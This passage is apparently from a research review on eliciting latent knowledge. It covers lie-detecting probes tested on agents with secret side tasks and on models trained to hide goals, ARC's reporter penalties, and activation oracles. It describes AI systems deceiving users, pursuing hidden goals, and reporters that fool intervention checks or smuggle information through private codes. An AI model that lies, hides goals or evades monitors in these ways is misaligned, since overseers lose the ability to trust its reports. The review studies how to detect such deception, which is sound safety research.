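The floor is the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. For hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. When the questions did not get harder, it recovered 89%. CCS recovered 54% in the hardest test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's.

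Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer for Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's wrong output. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the training task, so they did not need Bob's questions to choose it.

The successful probes clearly did not just report the model's upcoming output, but it is harder to tell whether they reported the answer the model represented as correct. The model could presumably still add when the prompt mentioned Bob, so the answer it represented as correct usually was correct. The score also compares a probe only with the truth, so when the model represented a wrong answer as correct, a probe would score higher by giving the right answer than by reporting the model's.

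Questions that the model gets wrong even for Alice can show whether a probe reports what the model represents or predicts what is true. A probe that repeats the model's mistakes is following the model, while one that avoids them has another source for the right answer. The recovery figures do not separate these questions from the rest.

It is also unclear whether the model is making a mistake when it gives Bob's answers. Several sets of prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* that, say, a certain city is a capital. An answer that is wrong about the city can still correctly describe what Bob thinks, so a model that gives it need not believe anything false or hide anything.

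In a reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers did not follow the model's output on Alice's prompts. This suggests that Bob's answers remain readable while the model answers correctly. If the activations contain both answers in both situations, readability alone cannot make one of them the model's belief. Something else must, such as the role each answer plays in the model's other behaviour.

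### Probes as lie detectors

Many people who want such probes would not mind this uncertainty. Someone responsible for an AI system may need an alarm more than an explanation, just as a doctor can use a reliable blood test before anyone understands why it works. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. They also built a detector that learned what probe readings look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual readings, without determining which answer was right. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

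If the aim is usefulness, a probe should be compared with other detectors, especially classifiers that see only the text, which can also do well. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to conceal a secret word, and both text-only and internal methods recovered it.

Other comparisons have given mixed results. Probes have matched or beaten text-only monitors at predicting whether a model's response will be safe and at detecting lies told in reply to unsafe requests. But internal methods did not help an AI agent that audits other models, and Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on models with a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reviews these findings and reports much better results, including in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes failed.

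Their probes detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. By this definition, a mistaken model that tries to mislead someone can tell a knowing falsehood that happens to be true, as in the last row of the Canberra table. The definition needs some way to establish belief, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

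- The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the result of a search that the model ran.
- The model makes the claim when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and denies it only under pressure.
- The model did well in training that required it to absorb the claim.

They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts in which a reader can tell from the conversation, or from well-known facts, whether the model's last statement is false. In many of them, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model answers yes or no. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange, so it can do much more computation of its own than a linear probe can.

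They tested the probes on AI agents that were given a legitimate task and, in some runs, a secret one as well. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe scored 98.7 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. The best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions scored 97.7. On the BashArena tests, the probe scored 98.0 and the monitor 97.6. The margins are small, but a probe takes far less compute to run.

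The comparison does not show that activations beat every text monitor. These monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (its standing instructions), while the activations can carry information from the system prompt. One comparison also left out commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because they blocked too many requests. Still, to succeed, a probe had to distinguish the agent's secret actions from its earlier, innocent ones in the same run, not just detect that the agent had secret instructions.

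A test with identical text is more informative about the model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models trained to have hidden goals. Both denied having a certain goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally the same, so a text-only classifier had no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The probe scored 99.5. With a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

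These probes were trained mainly on falsehoods that any careful reader could spot, and their labels contained no information about the models' goals. Their success is good evidence that they detect something about the model that is not in the text. It is weaker evidence that they detect its beliefs, because a model may also respond differently to a goal that is familiar from its training.

When texts differ, it is difficult to separate what the text contributes from what the model contributes. Braun tested whether a model's activations show that it was trained on certain benchmark questions, after subtracting an estimate of what differences in the text would explain. One result seemed significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in that estimate.

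### Where nobody can check the detector

Even someone who wants only a working detector has to check it against what the model believes, and each way of establishing those beliefs has limits. Evidence in the conversation covers only falsehoods that a reader could detect. Comparing the model's answers with and without pressure fails if the model tells the same lie in every situation, because the lie then counts as the model's belief. Evidence from training requires researchers to know what the model had to learn, which is easiest when they planted the belief themselves.

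Even a good detector needs people to check its alarms. Suppose one denial in 1,000 is a lie and the detector performs as it did on the hidden goals. Among 100,000 denials, it flags 94 of the 100 lies and about 3,000 of the 99,900 honest denials, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. If investigators can check whether a flagged denial is a lie, the detector saves them a lot of work, since they can ignore the 97% of denials it doesn't flag. Otherwise, they can't tell which of the roughly 3,100 alarms are correct.

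The cases that worried Christiano and colleagues are of this kind, because nobody can label them correctly. A detector trained on falsehoods people can recognise may have learned to act like the human simulator and flag only statements a careful person would reject. Such a detector would not flag the system's report that the diamond was safe, even if a plan had corrupted the SmartVault's camera.

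Researchers can imitate this situation by withholding labels they have, as Mallen and colleagues did with the hard questions. If a probe succeeds on those questions, it is more likely to work on questions that humans cannot answer. But for addition, "hard" meant only that the smaller of the two numbers was large. A probe that generalises from small sums to large ones might still fail to generalise from familiar tampering to tampering that no one can recognise.

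To trust a detector there, users need a reason to expect that whatever made it accurate on the labelled cases will still be present. The best reason would be that the detector reads a representation of the diamond that the predictor uses in both kinds of case. That is a claim about how the original network works, so the objection to trained readouts applies again.

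## Whether training can make a reporter translate

Users would have a reason to trust a reporter on cases nobody can check if its training guaranteed a direct translator. Labels alone can't guarantee this, because the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that people can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a second term to add to the reporter's loss:

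$$L(r) = L_{\text{answers}}(r) + \lambda R(r).$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ is the reporter's average error on the labelled cases, $R$ is a penalty for some other feature that human simulators should have and translators should not, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. If two reporters make the same errors, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total.

Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, which reproduces them. Suppose the direct translator has an error of 1 on each mistaken label and the simulator has an error of 0. The translator still has the lower total loss if the share of mistaken labels is below $\lambda(R_{\text{human}} - R_{\text{direct}})$, so a penalty that clearly favours the translator would allow for some mistaken labels.

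### Better labels and the search for counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues first considered improving the labels, for example by having a person operate the vault and label the results. An operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will find nothing wrong. Training on the operator's labels penalizes a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that reasons with the same human concepts and checks all 100 weaknesses.

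AI assistants could go further by helping people discover new science and use it to devise harder cases. But learning through experiment and argument may take far more computation than training a network to predict, so the predictor could still model things people don't understand. This improved human simulator would still give wrong answers about a plan that relies on physics beyond human understanding.

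The researchers treat their work as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a possible predictor on which the method would produce the wrong reporter. In most of their examples, the predictor and the people who label its cases each make inferences using a Bayes net, a set of variables and the probabilities that link them. The two nets can have quite different variables.

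The breaker needs only one example to win, even if no real network is likely to resemble it. The example disproves the guarantee that a method always produces a direct translator, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on present systems could fail on stronger ones with little warning. They also think that real networks, being messier than Bayes nets, might run into the same problems later. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works on Bayes nets of up to $10^9$ parameters and on real networks of up to $10^{12}$.

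### Penalties on complexity and computation time

A penalty on the reporter's complexity, such as the sum of its squared weights, looks promising because the human simulator has to contain everything people use to make sense of events, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. Training a separate reporter for one question, such as where the diamond is, would increase the difference in complexity, because the translator would then need only a few concepts and the simulator would still need the whole human model.

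The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human simulator's complexity doesn't change, because it depends on how people think, but there is no obvious limit to how complex translation can become. In the Game of Life example, one kind of object is an easily stored pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally. If the objects were patterns of a million cells, the translator would have to store every cell of each one, while the rule people use, that the object moves diagonally, would hardly get longer. Once the predictor is large enough, the penalty selects the human simulator.

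Mallen and colleagues' quirky models provide some evidence about a milder case, since linear probes too simple to simulate a person often tracked the correct answer on Bob's hard questions. The experiment doesn't count against the breaker's example, which concerns predictors that have no simple translation.

The second penalty is on computation time. To answer even one question, the human simulator must work out a human picture of the whole situation, whereas the translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, looking up an answer could mean reading and combining many of them. Let $T(N)$ and $S(N)$ be the times that translation and simulation take with a predictor of size $N$. The penalty favours the translator only while $T(N) < S(N)$, and if $S$ is constant, a growing $T$ will eventually exceed it.

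However, $S$ may not be constant, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. A Bayes net is easy to run forwards from causes to effects, but working backwards from observations can be extremely hard, since many combinations of causes might explain the same observations. The predictor has to work backwards to make its predictions, and the translator starts from the results. The human simulator uses only the videos and the actions, so it has to work backwards again. If larger predictors solve harder problems, the simulator has more work to repeat.

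This advantage appears only if the training cases contain hard enough problems. The simulator has to match the translator only on questions that people can label, and those may take little inference. Adding very hard problems doesn't necessarily help. For example, a person who encrypts a message knows what it says and could label the case correctly, but the predictor couldn't decipher it, so the translator would have nothing to reuse. The training set needs problems that the predictor has solved using a lot of computation and whose answers people know in some other way.

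Christiano and colleagues don't know how to build such a set, but they can't rule one out, and they find this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones. They would also be satisfied if the fastest reporter contained a translator along with some shortcuts. They could then search for information, such as a dictionary between the two nets, that helps people with AI assistance do well on the penalised task. Those people would get honest answers by keeping the dictionary and dropping the shortcuts. The researchers think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work.

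### Penalties on what the reporter depends on

The third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the prediction of the later video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the translator needs the diamond's location, which the predictor computes earlier. So the proposal penalizes a reporter for all the computation that produces the activations it reads. It also penalizes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

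Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because that determines what a person will believe.

The order can also be reversed. Another robber first corrupts the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if the corruption works. When the camera is corrupted, it is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter could therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is. This rule never takes longer than waiting for proof that the diamond is safe, and is sometimes faster. If it saves time on any of the training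 cases, training can select it, and the reporter will then wrongly answer "yes" when the second robber steals the diamond.

The fourth penalty is for working with too many predictors. A translator might find the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense on a predictor that arranges its variables differently. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way. Let $\theta$ be the predictor's weights, $\theta_r$ the reporter's, and $D(\theta, r)$ a measure of how implausible the reporter's answers look to a person when it reads that predictor. The penalty is

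$$R(r) = C(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} C(\theta') + \lVert \theta_r \rVert^2, \qquad C(\theta) = D(\theta, r) + \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

The difference between the first two terms is large if the reporter would work just as well with a much simpler predictor $\theta'$, and close to zero if it works only with the real one. A translator's weights describe how to read the predictor, so they would in effect also describe much of the predictor itself.

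A human simulator can avoid this penalty with a spot check. It stores a description of the real predictor, checks the predictor it is given against that description before each answer, and outputs nonsense if they differ, so it works with only one predictor. The description adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous predictor can be. The Game of Life, for example, has three rules however many cells the grid has. Christiano and colleagues concede that a realistic predictor must also represent the starting conditions, including the people in them, and that these are complicated. They doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work but don't consider the matter settled.

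### Inconsistent answers across cases

The human simulator tries to give a convincing answer about each case separately. The fifth penalty applies when its answers across many cases form a pattern that the world would be unlikely to produce.

In the researchers' example, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops a robber and a 1% chance that the camera is tampered with, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases. Some plans have a feature $X$, such as repeatedly accessing one place in the computer's memory. The predictor represents $X$ as raising the chance of tampering to 49%, but people think $X$ makes no difference.

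With $X$ present, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who sees such a video thinks tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely, and that they rarely occur together. The human simulator therefore splits that half evenly between the two.

| Reporter, when $X$ is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
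| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

In the simulator's answers, the two events occur together far less often than independent events would. In a real vault, it might also be impossible for both to happen at once, but the simulator's answers would still show a stronger negative correlation than the translator's. A penalty could target this difference in correlation.

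To avoid the penalty, a reporter could start with the simulator's answers, find the correlations likely to be noticed, and adjust its answers to cancel them. It would have to identify the human model's mistakes, but a model only slightly better than the human one might be enough for that, without running the huge predictor on many cases. If the human model has $N$ variables, the slightly better model has $2N$ and the predictor has $10^{12}N$, then running the slightly better model many times still takes little computation compared with running the predictor.

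Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", but complexity theory gives some reason for hope. Two provers who can't communicate and don't know each other's questions find it much harder to keep a false story consistent than a single prover does. A reporter that doesn't know which other cases people will compare with its answer may be in a similar position, and telling the truth might then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

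### Rewarding informative answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose ways to train a reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mostly for ideas that survived all the counterexamples it had already published. *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by how they fail.

One group of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. This could favor the translator over the human simulator because two predictions can have the same video even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers for both, while the translator distinguishes them. But a reporter can also vary its answers without translating. It can work out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, use the predictor's activations as a random seed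 to pick one, and answer as if that situation were real. On the labelled cases, people are sure what happened, so any situation it picks gives the right answer.

Other proposals reward answers only if they help a second AI model, for example to predict the later video. In one version, the part of the predictor that produces the video receives only the reporter's answers. If a plan will corrupt the camera in a way people wouldn't recognise, a translator's answers would include the corruption, while a human simulator's would omit it and make the prediction wrong.

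A reporter can also transmit information through the wording of its answers, or by using a private code to answer questions whose answers nobody can check. The answers to a thousand such yes-or-no questions could carry up to 1,000 bits. Limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder, but could also make the predictor worse by restricting what information passes through. The reporter always has some freedom in how it answers, especially when people consider tampering possible, because many different stories then fit the same video.

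In a related proposal, the predictor passes its description of events to a model that reasons as people do, and uses that model's conclusions. An honest description would save the predictor work, but a false one might save more, because the reporter could describe an imaginary room with a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. To say what happens next in that room, the human-like model would have to do the calculation.

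Another approach is to start with a weak predictor, which is simple to translate, and train a new reporter each time the predictor improves. The penalty applies only to the change from one reporter to the next. Machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope, that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small. The Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor might gradually develop a second way of predicting, such as tracking whole objects instead of cells in the Game of Life. The reporter would need a complete new dictionary to translate the second way, even while the predictor hardly uses it. Simulating a person in those cases could be a smaller change, so training might produce a reporter that translates one way of predicting and simulates people for the other.

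### Training on interventions

Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal tests a reporter by what happens when people edit the predictor:

1. Choose a question and a new answer, such as "no" to whether the diamond is in the vault at noon.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed activations.
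4. Ask the reporter other questions and have a person judge whether the answers fit the change.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the edit changes the predictor's representation of the diamond, and the predictor computes the consequences. If it is a human simulator, the smallest edit might change only the predicted picture at noon. Nothing else depends on that picture, so the answers would describe the diamond as missing at noon and back a minute later, and the person would mark them as implausible.

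This test is close to the ones Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues used on their Othello probes, except that here the result also trains the reporter. Training on the test can produce reporters that pass for the wrong reason. The reporter could treat a few activations as a signal. While they look normal, it simulates a person. If they have changed, it decodes the change as a message about the edit and answers as a person who knew about the edit would. Changing the signal takes a smaller edit than moving the diamond, so step 2 would select that edit, and all later answers would fit. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps passed causal tests in much the same way, because the maps themselves contained the required answers.

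Adding noise after the edit could erase the message, but a reporter could store the message in many places, and the noise might also disturb a translator's answers. Demski's method would be safer if each answer depended on a few fixed activations, because people could then check whether an edit had changed the right ones. The Center doesn't think this is possible in general. For example, a predictor that keeps a list of facts might store the diamond's location in a different place each time.

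### Labels from interpretability experts

All these methods label answers about the vault, whereas c.trout proposes labeling answers about the network itself. The reporter receives one part of the predictor and a question about what that part represents, and training compares the reporter's answer with what interpretability experts concluded after studying the same part. Training starts with small parts and works up to the questions people care about. The experts could also begin while the predictor is still small and follow each representation as it develops. The reporter would then receive earlier versions of the network along with the experts' interpretations of them.

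Training on the experts' labels addresses the objection to trained readouts more directly than any penalty does. A reporter that ignores the predictor's structure could get every label about the diamond right, but it would get many of the experts' labels wrong. However, the experts must first understand a good deal of the network, and c.trout concedes that the field is far from this and that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes. The reporter could learn to simulate an expert instead of someone who watches the video, but that would be an improvement only if the experts' methods are reliable.

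For the hardest predictors, experts would face the same problem as the builder. Where interpretations have to be complex, experts would need rules for choosing between them. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone who could state those rules exactly could also use them as a penalty in training.

### Using several imperfect reporters

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties, designs and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator reports only what a person would notice, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

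Rejecting every plan that any reporter flags would also reject some safe plans. If ten reporters each independently flag 1% of safe plans, people would reject almost 10% of them. Requiring the reporters to agree would reduce these false alarms, but a majority of human simulators could then outvote the one translator.

### From penalties to explanations

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, published in October 2024, describes most of the methods in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

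The newer approach grew out of a suggestion near the end of that report to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at one minute to be there at the next. A translator and a human simulator could give identical answers that follow this pattern, but for different reasons. The translator's answers might follow it because the predictor has one unit for each minute and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for stories that people find consistent.

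The Alignment Research Center later described its method as a search for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. Its simple example is the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life that moves diagonally and so links what happens in one place to what happens later in another. To automate the search, researchers need a precise account of what counts as a reason, and much of the Center's later work is on this more basic problem. The Center has developed methods that estimate certain averages by mathematical analysis about as efficiently as random sampling does, and it has launched a contest to improve such estimates for networks with random weights.

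Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026 and explains the plan in *Returning to ARC*. The plan depends on two assumptions: that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano considers the first very likely and the second less than 50% likely. If both are true, people could explain why a model is accurate on its training cases and predict when it will stop being accurate, for instance because it tells the truth only when it detects that it is in training. Such an explanation of a reporter should show whether its correct answers come from the predictor's representation of the diamond or from a simulation of human reasoning. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that the Center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

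## Language models that answer questions about another model's activations

The Alignment Research Center is looking for explanations that could justify trusting a reporter, but other researchers have built reporters that accept any question in plain English. They take a pretrained language model and train it to read the activations of another language model, called the target. This training does not penalise a reporter for working out the answers by itself, so a lot depends on what the reporter learns from the labels and how the researchers test it.

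### How LatentQA makes its labels

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, named the task and trained a verbalizer for it. Nobody can look at a list of activations and write down what it means, so they started from instructions whose effects are predictable:

1. OpenAI's model o1-preview invents an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and a user's message to go with it, such as a question about the colour of the sky.
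2. It writes a reply that obeys the instruction, then questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour. If the question is how the assistant will speak, the right answer is "Like a pirate".
3. The target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads the conversation, and the researchers copy its activations at layer 15.
4. They insert these activations at the first layer of a second copy of Llama, add the question, and train this copy to give the answer.

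The dataset has 16,732 examples. A verbalizer that receives the activations for the instruction itself could recover its words, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", and answer from those. Pan and colleagues therefore often supply only the activations for the user's message. The target's attention layers have carried some information about the instruction into these activations, and the verbalizer has to answer from that.

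In one test, the target model had a hidden instruction to imitate one of 25 scientists. The verbalizer received only the activations for the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole visible conversation. The verbalizer's answers led to the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. For example, one reply mentioned a codebreaker, which could be Alan Turing or Claude Shannon, but the verbalizer's answer included information theory, which fits only Shannon.

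### How activation oracles learn to read

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on a much larger mixture of tasks.

| Training task | Examples | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about hidden instructions | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive | 336,000 | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Predicting the words before or after the copied activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

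Their formula for inserting the copied activations $v_i$, rescaled to match the size of the oracle's own activations $h_i$, is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

Pan and colleagues had replaced the activations instead of adding to them. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at their chosen layer, the activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

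The oracle starts as a copy of the target, and for the open models, training adjusts only a small set of added weights. For Qwen3-8B, training takes about 10 hours on one H100 GPU. The researchers then apply the oracle to versions of the target that have since learned something new, without retraining the oracle on them.

None of the answers used to train an oracle come from the target model's own behaviour. The tuned lens learns to match the model's predictions, but an oracle learns to predict the words that actually came next, even where the target would have predicted others. In half of the prediction examples, the oracle must instead predict the words that came before, which directly rewards it for recovering the input text.

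### A readout with knowledge of its own

Unlike a linear probe, which has no knowledge before training, a verbalizer starts with billions of trained weights that contain much the same knowledge as the target's, and it can reason. Suppose the target has read "players such as LeBron James" and the question is which sport he plays. A linear probe must either find basketball in the activations or learn from its labels which names go with which sports. A verbalizer only has to recover the name, because its own weights already link LeBron James to basketball. Its answer would be right even if the target had represented nothing about basketball.

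This verbalizer would be much like the human simulator. A verbalizer can always answer this way in principle, because different texts give a language model different activations.

A verbalizer can also combine details that the target never combined. If a user writes "colour", gives prices in pounds and complains about the Tube, the target may represent each detail without concluding that the user lives in London. A verbalizer asked where the user lives could infer this itself, just as the XOR head combined three units that the AND network kept separate. Selectivity would not detect either problem, because it measures how well a readout learns random labels, and the verbalizer had its knowledge before it saw any labels.

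Pan and colleagues report that their verbalizer averaged 70% on six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes. They suggest that a more capable model is better at reading activations, but such a model can also answer more of the questions without them.

### Secrets that are in the weights but not in the text

The best evidence for oracles comes from targets that have learned something their input does not mention. In one test, the researchers used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word without saying it. They sent each copy the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", then gave its activations to the oracle and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

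Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated the test with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. They copied activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before the target had written any hints. The oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases. Every target received the same prompts, and the oracle received the same questions about each target, so without activations no oracle could have averaged more than one right answer in 20.

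This is strong evidence that oracles can convey privileged information. The text, the questions and the oracle were the same for all 20 targets, so only the activations could have revealed which word went with which target. The oracle also can't have memorised these pairings, because its training included no activations from these targets.

However, the oracle may still have inferred part of its answer. A target that is about to give a hint for "leaf" may represent "green" and "tree", and the oracle could guess "leaf" from those. Its answer would then depend on privileged information, but it would not be a translation of anything in the target that means "leaf".

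### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues (not the group that studied Othello-GPT) examined the tests that earlier researchers had used for verbalizers. They trained a verbalizer on the LatentQA data, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and verbalizer. They then asked an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions, giving it the input text but no activations.

In a second comparison, they trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. Given the activations for every token, this copy reproduced texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts. The ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. The table shows the share of correct answers.

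| Kind of fact | Trained verbalizer | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

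With Ministral, another language model, the trained verbalizer averaged 0.61 and the text-only model 0.68. Li and colleagues also tested Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model. It averaged 0.38 with Llama and 0.27 with Ministral.

The equal averages leave open whether the verbalizer used anything beyond the text. The verbalizer did better on both questions about athletes, which might reflect privileged information. But only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted, which puts ordinary chat models at a disadvantage because they take longer to reach the answer.

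The reconstructions show that a verbalizer could rebuild the text in practice. Rebuilding works much less well from the activations at a single token, where the reconstruction often has the right form but the wrong details. For example, a release date of May 2, 2003 was reconstructed as September 23, 2003. Even so, answers based on such reconstructions matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

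### Invented people

Next, Li and colleagues tested the verbalizer on facts that could not be inferred from the input text. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained targets on 500 biographies and interviews for each person but did not show these texts to the verbalizer. At test time, the target's input was only "My name is" and the person's name.

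The data came in three versions. In the first, the facts suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the third, everything was made up, including the names, as with Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. The table shows the share of correct answers about countries when Llama was the target.

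| Version | Trained verbalizer | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the names | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Made-up names and facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the made-up facts, every method scored zero for all six attributes, even though the target model had learned many of these facts. When the researchers prompted it directly, it recalled 50% to 92% of them, depending on the attribute.

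Only 3% of the countries the verbalizer gave for the shuffled target were the ones the target had learned, while 94% were the ones that suited the names. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge of the world. This is plausible, but the target had that knowledge too. It was a version of Llama, and before its extra training it would have associated the name Mohammad Aziz with countries such as Pakistan. The verbalizer may have correctly read this older association, which the new facts had not erased.

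The zero scores on made-up facts also have more than one possible cause. The target may have learned a person's favourite sport but not retrieve it when it merely reads the name. Or the activations may contain the sport, but the verbalizer can't name it because "Zephyrball" never appeared in its training data. Only the second would be a failure to translate what is in the activations.

### How much of the last result is chance

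In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on facts about made-up people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on those facts. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but this one answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

The experiment used 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. Random guessing among those answers would therefore be right at least 10% of the time, and always giving the most common answer could do better. The table compares the verbalizer's scores with two others. The middle column shows scores when the target had learned the facts but the questions were about people the verbalizer had not learned about. The last column shows how well the model recalled facts from its own training before it learned to read activations.

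| Attribute | Target lacks the facts | Target has the facts | Verbalizer's own recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Drink | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Sport | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Random guessing could explain all of the score for countries and more than a third of most of the other scores. The score for food is harder to explain by guessing, unless almost half of the people had the same favourite. But the verbalizer can't simply have repeated facts it already had about each person, or it would have scored far higher than 26% on sport. Its average score was also about the same whether or not the target had the facts, so much of the score in both cases may come from limiting its guesses to the list of possible answers.

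The scores for Patchscopes, between 24% and 50%, are even weaker evidence. It produces one output for each of the verbalizer's 32 layers, and the researchers counted a question as correct if any output contained the answer. With ten equally common answers, 32 independent random guesses would include the right one

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 97\%$$

of the time. The real outputs are not independent, and many may contain none of the ten answers, but a score of 50% clearly requires no knowledge of the people. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on the shuffled facts. Patchscopes had scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, and a text-only Llama with 32 attempts scored 0.19 on both.

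The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that verbalizers can attribute to a target model information that it lacks. The ordinary Llama had not been trained on the word Zephyrball, so a verbalizer that gives this answer must have supplied the word itself. It is unclear how often verbalizers do this by using information they learned about a particular person rather than by guessing.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. In one example, the target had processed text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The verbalizer correctly answered that the currency was the New Zealand dollar when the question was worded as a tentative suggestion of the forint, but answered that it was "indeed the Shekel" when the question was worded as a firm claim that it must be the shekel.

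### How the oracles' authors reply

To address the problem of text reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on a set they made of 100 invented people with shuffled facts. On open models, an untrained copy was right about 5% of the time, and an oracle with the full training was right about 14% of the time. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, oracles reached 35%, although adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

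They give two reasons why 14% may be better than it sounds. Linear probes had reached only about 25% on Li and colleagues' made-up people, so the activations may contain little information to read. The targets' ability to use what they knew also depended on the form of the question. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. If a target can use a fact only when the question takes a familiar form, its activations may barely represent that fact when it reads the person's name.

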